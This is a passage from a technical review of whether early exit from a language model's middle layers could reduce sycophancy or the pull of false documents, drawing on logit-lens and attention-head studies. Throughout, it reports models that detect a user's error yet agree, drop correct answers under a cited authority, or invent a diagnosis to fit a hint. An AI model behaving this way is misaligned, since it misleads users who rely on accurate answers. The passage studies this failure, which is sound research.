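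The multiple-choice format may explain part of the contrast with film reviews. The letter D doesn't describe helium the way "Negative" describes a hostile review, so the model has to look up which letter stands for helium. Film-review prompts answered with "Yes" and "No" also lacked the middle-layer peak.

An open-ended question, such as the capital of Australia, would be a fairer test. Chen and colleagues found that eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same on trivia questions without answer letters, but their lens curves cover only multiple choice. If a user's belief in Sydney reaches the final position at around layer 12, it does so well before "Canberra" is normally readable, judging by the one-word facts that Gupta and colleagues decoded from the closely related Llama3-8B. This compares different models and questions, so it only suggests that early exit would help little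 on open-ended questions too.

An early exit could also be accurate where lens probabilities are near chance, because calibration might still recover a weak preference for the right option. Settling the question would take an experiment like the one on false labels, with accuracy measured at every layer and the exit layer chosen on separate questions. The experiment should also include users who state correct opinions.

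Two further results suggest that findings from one model or prompt may not carry over to another. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the late heads had almost the same effect as in the instruction-tuned version, but the ten strongest opinion heads had less than half the effect (0.051 against 0.116). Instruction tuning therefore strengthens the early influence of an opinion, but most of the models in the false-label experiments had only been pretrained. When users asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when users stated an opinion, and several of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer.

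### Model size and the late override

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models do detect the user's error and then agree regardless. Most of the evidence comes from attention heads in twelve models, but one analysis uses the logit lens on three. In each prompt, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. Pandey sorted the trials with a wrong answer by whether the model eventually agreed, and computed at each layer

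$$\mathrm{DIFF}_\ell = \text{mean log-odds}_{\text{disagreed}} - \text{mean log-odds}_{\text{agreed}}$$

where the log-odds compare one reply with its opposite. The last column of the table shows how far the highest value exceeds the final one.

| Model | Highest DIFF | Layer | Final DIFF | Excess over final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 | 19 of 26 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60 | 30 of 32 | 3.49 | 89% |
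| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 | 80 of 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey interprets a peak followed by a decline as the pattern seen with false demonstrations. On this reading, the override is a distinct late event in small models and disappears in large ones.

However, DIFF does not measure accuracy, and a peak in it is weak evidence of an override. If a model first favoured the correct reply on every question and then switched to agreeing with the user in the late layers on some of them, the two groups of trials would look alike in the middle layers and separate at the end. DIFF would then start small and grow, as it does in Llama-3.1-70B. A high value at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B suggests instead that the trials that end in agreement already differ from the others at that depth.

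As an invented example, suppose the average log-odds of the correct reply at layer 19 are +12 in trials that end in disagreement and −8 in trials that end in agreement, and that at the final layer they are +5 and −4. DIFF falls from 20 to 9, close to the Gemma result, but neither average changes sign, so exiting at layer 19 would typically return the same replies as the full model. DIFF would decline in the same way if the logits generally shrank in the last layers.

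Even on Pandey's interpretation, early exit would gain little in Mistral-7B, where the peak comes two layers before the end. The link with size is also uncertain, because the three models come from different developers and differ in their training. Llama-3.1-8B is a closer comparison for Llama-3.1-70B, and the curves from Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues don't show the right answer leading in the 8B model's middle layers either. Those studies used other prompts and measures, but the absence of a late override in the 70B model may have more to do with the Llama family than with size.

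The experiments on attention heads are better evidence that models detect the user's error, though they don't clearly favour early exit. Pandey found that many of the heads that respond differently to true and false statements also respond differently depending on whether the user is right. Silencing 13 of these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts hardly changed (69% to 70%), so the heads evidently reduce sycophancy in that model. In Qwen3-8B, however, silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 points. In Qwen2.5-72B, the shared heads lie in layers 50 to 79 of 80, so an exit halfway through would skip all of them. Because the results from the two smaller models conflict, they don't show whether this would make Qwen2.5-72B more or less sycophantic.

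Further training has a stronger record. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and its sycophancy rate in these tests was 3.5%, compared with 39% for the older model. Pandey also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,000 pairs of good and bad replies to users' claims, which reduced its rate from 28% to 2%. Neither change requires skipping layers when the model runs.

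### Opinions that act through written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and an opinion in the prompt can influence that reasoning as well as the layers that produce the answer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared direct answers with step-by-step ones in six models, all now older systems. The prompt contained either the user's own suggestion or one attributed to a Stanford professor. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer they had given without the suggestion.

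| Model | User, direct | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

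Written reasoning helped five of the six models keep their right answers, often by a wide margin, but it made sycophancy more common in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Feng and colleagues used the tuned lens to track which answer the open models preferred as the models wrote their reasoning. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten parts and measured the logit of the model's original answer minus that of the suggested one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the final layer already favoured the suggested answer before the first word, though less so when the prompt asked for reasoning. The preference then shifted as the model wrote. When a model kept its original answer in a direct response but switched to the suggested one after reasoning, its preference began closer to the original answer and moved towards the suggested one.

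Some of this drift occurs because Feng and colleagues grouped the samples by final answer, so each group's curve had to end on the side matching that answer. The curves' starting points are more informative because they indicate that the model's state before the first word doesn't determine the final answer. The lens again measures a preference at each layer, and the study didn't let the models answer from an intermediate layer.

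The text a model writes is a separate route by which an opinion can affect its answer, as an example from Joswin and colleagues shows. Qwen3-8B was asked which supplement would help a newborn whose nappies smell of caramel. Without a hint, it recognised maple syrup urine disease and correctly chose thiamine. When given the hint that a physician favoured tetrahydrobiopterin, it wrote that the smell suggested phenylketonuria, a different disease for which that supplement makes sense. The hinted answer then followed from the model's own text.

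Exiting early at the answer token can't fix the error once the model's reasoning contains the false diagnosis, because that diagnosis is available to every layer that runs, including the first. Even if the physician's hint had no effect on a middle layer, the diagnosis would still support the wrong supplement. Preventing the false diagnosis would require exiting early while the model writes its reasoning, and direct readouts from middle layers are poorly suited to producing longer text.

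In another case, Gemma-2-9B correctly reasoned that a patient with untreated diabetes would have low bicarbonate in his urine, but then picked the physician's option, which listed it as high. Feng and colleagues found that the most common flaw in sycophantic answers to questions with a right answer was a conclusion that did not match the reasoning. In such cases, it may be enough to hide the opinion while the model chooses its final option, since the written reasoning already supports the right one. One way to do this, which neither study tried, is to block attention to the opinion at that step. This would still use all the layers, but traces of the opinion could remain in the vectors of the reasoning.

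## When a document contradicts what the model learned

Skipping GPT-J's late layers helped against false labels because those layers weakened the right answer. A document that contradicts what the model learned in training may have the opposite effect, with middle layers favoring the document's answer and late layers restoring the learned one. If the document is false, exiting early would then produce an error that the full model avoids.

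Stopping early moves the answer towards memory if the late layers favour the document, and towards the document if they favour memory. There is evidence for both cases.

### Passage answers that disappear in late layers

The evidence that late layers favour memory comes mainly from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages and puts them in the prompt before the question. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, sampled 500 cases of conflict from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. In these cases the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong. In one of their examples, the passage dates the "right to buy" scheme to 1980, but the model answers 1979. They applied the logit lens at every layer and counted how often the passage's answer ranked first at some point but was not the final prediction:

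| What happened to the passage's answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first in middle layers, lost in later ones | 154 | 30.8% |
| Ranked first until the last layer, lost there | 128 | 25.6% |
| Neither | 218 | 43.6% |

Ma, Zhang and Nie say the first two groups, 282 cases in all, make up over 56% of the errors. They don't say which model's errors they counted. Their other experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B.

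The 56% is an upper bound on what an early exit could recover, like the 75% that Kaya and colleagues reported for image networks. The sample is also one-sided because it includes only questions the full model got wrong, on which a middle layer can only do as well or better. It leaves out questions on which the middle layers gave a wrong answer from memory and the late layers replaced it with the right one from the passage. The count is good evidence that late layers often discard a passage's answer when the model errs, but it doesn't establish that they favour memory overall.

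The 128 losses at the final layer are the easiest to interpret, because exiting one layer earlier would have returned the passage's answer each time. It is unknown how many other answers this would have made wrong.

CoRect tries to stop the loss. It compares runs with and without the context to pick a token $t$ that the passage supports, then looks for MLPs that lower the logit of $t$. These are the layers where $u_\ell^\top w_t < 0$, where $u_\ell$ is the MLP's output and $w_t$ is the row of the output matrix for $t$. CoRect subtracts the part of $u_\ell$ that lowers the logit. One test used NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the correct name in each passage with a plausible wrong one and gives credit for following the passage. Scores rose from 60.7% to 79.3% in Llama-3-8B and from 44.5% to 70.4% in Mistral-7B.

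A higher score on NQ-Swap means more false answers, so removing the MLPs' suppression of the passage's token made the model follow false passages more often. This is the most direct evidence that early exit could have the same effect, since it would also remove any suppression by late MLPs. The comparison is loose, though, because CoRect selects the passage's token and removes only the contributions that lower its logit, which necessarily raises that logit. Early exit would also remove the late attention heads that support the passage.

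Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, had earlier blamed late MLPs for a broader problem, in which a model given an accurate passage still writes something the passage contradicts or doesn't support. They compared faithful and unfaithful answers by Llama-2-7B-chat. For each MLP, they used the logit lens to decode the residual stream just before and just after it, and measured the distance between the two distributions, taking a large distance as a sign that the MLP was adding parametric knowledge. Late MLPs changed the prediction more in unfaithful answers, and amplifying these MLPs reduced the likelihood of faithful answers more than amplifying others did.

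Sun and colleagues connect their findings to early exit, suggesting that shallow layers can produce a truthful answer when the passage is sufficient and that deeper layers then interfere by adding memorized knowledge. Their measure can't fully support this, because it records how far an MLP moves the prediction, not where the information came from. An MLP that finishes turning a copied name into the right word would also score highly. They also traced much of the problem to attention. Most heads attended to the relevant text, but the model lost the retrieved information as it generated the answer. Their remedy therefore weakens late MLPs and strengthens copying heads, whereas an early exit would remove both.

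### Memory heads and context heads

The results for MLPs were different on a simpler task. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", using only countries whose capitals the model knew. They zeroed the output of MLPs or attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Zeroing early MLPs had a large effect, but zeroing late ones had little or none. At the last position, the middle and late attention layers mattered most.

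Jin and colleagues found two groups of attention heads with opposite effects. Memory heads promote the answer learned during training ("Paris"), and context heads promote the one in the prompt ("Rome"). Both groups lie in the middle-to-late layers. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, attention retrieved the answer mainly from layer 24 onward. An exit halfway through would therefore skip most of both groups, and the model might output neither city, or whichever one the earlier layers had made slightly more likely.

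Removing one group of heads and keeping the other was much more effective. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Jin and colleagues had chosen the heads using facts about capitals, and the benefit carried over unevenly to other facts. In GPT-J, removing context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 37.5% to 93.3% on capitals and from 41.5% to 63.3% on official languages, but only from 54.0% to 58.9% on questions about countries.

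The studies may disagree about late MLPs because they used different models or different tasks. Jin and colleagues examined two older models and tested recall of capitals, which takes one short answer, while the unfaithful answers in ReDeEP were often summaries or longer responses. The interventions also differ, since zeroing an MLP removes its normal contribution, but amplifying it, as Sun and colleagues did, can cause damage that its normal output would not. Late MLPs also did little harm under false labels in GPT-J, so for that model at least, the evidence points to attention instead.

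Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, question whether heads have fixed loyalties at all. They tested Gemma-2b on capitals with no conflict, with one false sentence, and with a coherent paragraph that gave persuasive evidence for the false answer. They then took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in the one-sentence case, and removed the same heads in the paragraph case:

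| Head removed | Change with one false sentence | Change with a coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect. Li, Chen and Tong call these context heads, but they would be memory heads in Jin and colleagues' terms, because removing them strengthens the prompt's answer. A head that supports the remembered answer against a bare false sentence can therefore support the false answer when the surrounding text is convincing. Four heads in one small model are too few to show how common this is.

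Their results for whole layers bear more directly on early exit. No layer's removal raised the probability of the remembered answer in all three conditions. Removing almost any layer lowered it when there was no conflict and raised it when the model was given the coherent paragraph. The second result is only weak evidence that early exit would help against persuasive falsehoods. The remembered answer started at a probability of just 0.03, so any damage that made the model less sure of the paragraph could have raised it.

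Removing several heads together also had unpredictable effects. With the coherent paragraph, removing the single most helpful head raised the remembered answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. An exit removes every head above a certain layer at once, so one can't predict its effect by adding up the effects of removing individual components.

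### Context outside the lens's view

The logit lens may also miss much of what a passage contributes. The output matrix hardly responds to some directions in the residual stream. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) call the least responsive 5% the "dark space". In the two models they studied most closely, it has 205 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. In layers 20 to 23, they shuffled only the dark part of the vectors among the positions of a prompt. As a control, they shuffled directions to which the output matrix responds more strongly, chosen so that shuffling them did equal damage to ordinary text prediction. The table shows how often the model preferred the passage's answer to the alternative when the passage contradicted real-world facts.

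| Model | Dataset | Normal | Dark part shuffled | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Shuffling the dark part lowered scores by at most two points on yes/no factual questions asked without a passage. So the dark directions matter for using context, much more in Qwen than in Llama, but hardly at all for recalling facts. They also matter well before layer 20. When Qwen3-8B had to repeat a random sequence of tokens, swapping the dark parts between sequences over four layers reduced its copying accuracy almost to zero, wherever the swap started between layer 4 and layer 20.

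Some of a false passage's influence could therefore be present at layer 16 without changing the answer an exit there returns. That would help early exit only if the right answer were already visible at that layer, and another result from the same experiment suggests it might not be. When Kuleshova and colleagues disrupted the dark part, the remembered answer became more likely, but so did an unrelated wrong answer, by almost the same amount. Weakening the passage apparently led the model to favor plausible answers in general, with no special advantage for the one it had learned.

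In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models write completions that supported or refuted a statement. At each layer, they subtracted the vector for the false completion from the vector for the true one to get a "truth vector" for that statement. They then measured the angle between the truth vectors with and without a relevant passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and closest in direction around layer 15 of 32. After that, the angle stayed about the same on most datasets. When the passage contradicted what the model had learned, the angle widened again in the late layers of three of the four models.

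This is further evidence that late layers keep responding to a conflict, but it doesn't show whether the model is moving towards the passage or back towards its memory, since the angle would widen either way. The instructions also told the models which completion to write, so the vectors don't reflect which answer a model would have given without them.

### DoLa, the opposite prescription

If facts emerge late, it makes sense to move further away from the early answer. *DoLa* (2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", takes this approach. Chuang, Xie and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's predictions of names and dates were still changing in the last few layers, while its predictions of words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle. In their example, about the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" has a high probability at every depth because it is a plausible kind of answer,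 but the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the higher layers.

DoLa scores each token by how much its probability has grown between an early layer $m$ and the final layer $L$:

$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_L(x)}{q_m(x)}$$

Here $q_\ell(x)$ is the probability of token $x$ at layer $\ell$, computed with the logit lens. DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability. Otherwise, an implausible token could score highest just because its probability rose from near zero. For each new token, DoLa picks the early layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's, within a range of layers chosen on validation data.

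DoLa and early exit can give different answers even when they use the same two layers. As an invented example, suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State and the only candidates are "Olympia" and "Seattle". In the first case, the model recalls the correct answer only in its late layers. In the second, it has the correct answer by the middle layer, but attention heads in later layers then copy "Seattle" from a false document.

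| Case | Middle layer (Olympia, Seattle) | Final layer (Olympia, Seattle) | Growth ratio (Olympia, Seattle) | Early exit | Full model | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact recalled late | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.40, 0.60 | 4.0, 0.67 | Seattle | Seattle | Olympia |
| False document copied late | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.57, 2.0 | Olympia | Seattle | Seattle |

The final layer is identical in both rows, so the model's output can't be used to decide which method to use. With two candidates, one probability must fall when the other rises. DoLa selects the candidate whose probability rises in the later layers, if it passes the cut-off, while early exit selects the one that led in the middle layers. DoLa would also go wrong in the cases from CoRect, where the right answer comes from the passage and leads in the middle layers, because it would favor the wrong memorized answer, whose probability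 rises again in the late layers.

In the original results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised a score that takes account of all the true and false options (MC2) by 13 to 23 points across four LLaMA models. The share of questions on which the model ranked the best answer first (MC1) rose from 25.6% to 32.2% in the smallest model, but changed by only +0.6, −1.2 and +0.3 points in the three larger ones. The improvement was therefore more in how the models spread probability over the options than in which option they ranked first.

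Later tests found less benefit. *Steering off Course* (2025) reports that most of the gains were not significant outside the first LLaMA models and Pythia, and that Qwen2-7B and Llama-2-70B got slightly worse on some measures. In the four models it plots, the right and wrong answers on TruthfulQA started to rise at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier layer can correct little. This also counts against early exit, which needs a layer where the right answer has risen and the wrong one hasn't.

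*PruneCD* (2025) identifies a more basic problem with DoLa on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DoLa often chose the earliest available layer, and the average entropy of its early distributions was 11.75, against 1.37 for the full model. With the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 11.76 in natural-log units. If *PruneCD* uses those units, the early distributions were almost uniform. Subtracting a uniform distribution changes every token's score by the same amount, so DoLa would return nearly the same answer as ordinary decoding.

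*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 versions of layer contrast on 200 questions that models had confidently got wrong and 200 they had confidently got right. Among the versions that kept at least 97% of the right answers, the best corrected only two to four more answers than it made wrong. Stronger contrast could do far worse, with one setting on a Qwen model keeping just 1% of the right answers.

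DoLa and early exit make opposite assumptions about when the right answer appears, but both need a readable early layer that differs from the final one in a useful way. Newer models often seem to lack such a layer, so DoLa's poor record on them isn't evidence that early exit would work better.

### Which way the late layers push

The kind of document affects which answer a model gives, but length and fluency alone don't determine it. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B gave the capital it had learned 46.3% of the time after a single false sentence and 95.5% of the time after GPT-3.5 had rewritten that sentence as a longer document. For GPT-2 XL, the rate fell from 59.2% to 47.2%. The persuasive paragraphs that Li, Chen and Tong used made Gemma give the false answer almost every time. A text that argues for a claim may have a different effect from one that only contains it.

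*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five recent models on 450 facts, mostly about films, books and similar works, varying the task and the strength of the models' memory. The context was one false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, but these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models first stated their own answers. In that setting, the models followed the false sentence less often when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, followed it on 84.6% of the most obscure third of questions and 53.8% of the most famous third.

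Task instructions had the largest effect. The models almost always followed the document when told to answer only from it, but when told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. These tests cover only final answers, not individual layers, but their results limit how often an early exit could change the answer. The share of conflicts in which an exit switches the answer from memory to the document, $p$, can't exceed the share in which the full model answers from memory. The share in which an exit switches the answer from the document to memory, $q$, can't exceed the share in which the full model answers from the document.

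For a model that accepts a lone false sentence 98% of the time, $p$ is at most 0.02. Early exit can hardly make such a document more influential, and it could help a lot if the remembered answer is readable in a middle layer. Llama-2-7B, by contrast, already gives the remembered answer in 95.5% of conflicts with the rewritten documents, so nearly every switch would be towards the false document. The risk that early exit increases a document's influence is therefore greatest for well-known facts, unconvincing documents and prompts that ask for the model's own knowledge, because in these cases the full model already favours its remembered answer.

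If an exit only ever moved answers towards memory, it would help whenever memory was more reliable than the documents. But it can switch answers in both directions. Let $s$ be the share of conflicts in which the document is right and memory wrong, and suppose that memory is right in the rest. If $p$ and $q$ are the same for true and false documents, an exit changes accuracy on these conflicts by

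$$s(p-q) + (1-s)(q-p) = (2s-1)(p-q)$$

When $q$ exceeds $p$, early exit helps only if documents are right in less than half of the conflicts. If late layers favoured memory, so that $p$ exceeded $q$, early exit would help only if documents were right in more than half. The formula ignores answers that match neither source, which may be common at layers where no answer is readable yet.

The studies of document conflict don't give $p$ or $q$ for current decoder-only models. Ma, Zhang and Nie counted switches away from the passage's answer but not switches to it, and the studies of heads and dark space intervened inside models but didn't score early exit. Wynn and colleagues scored early exit with misleading passages, but on T5-Large, an older encoder–decoder model. Its encoder processes the passage before the decoder starts generating, so stopping the decoder early skips none of the encoder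 layers that process it. T5-Large is therefore a poor guide to decoder-only models, in which the same layers process the passage and produce the answer.
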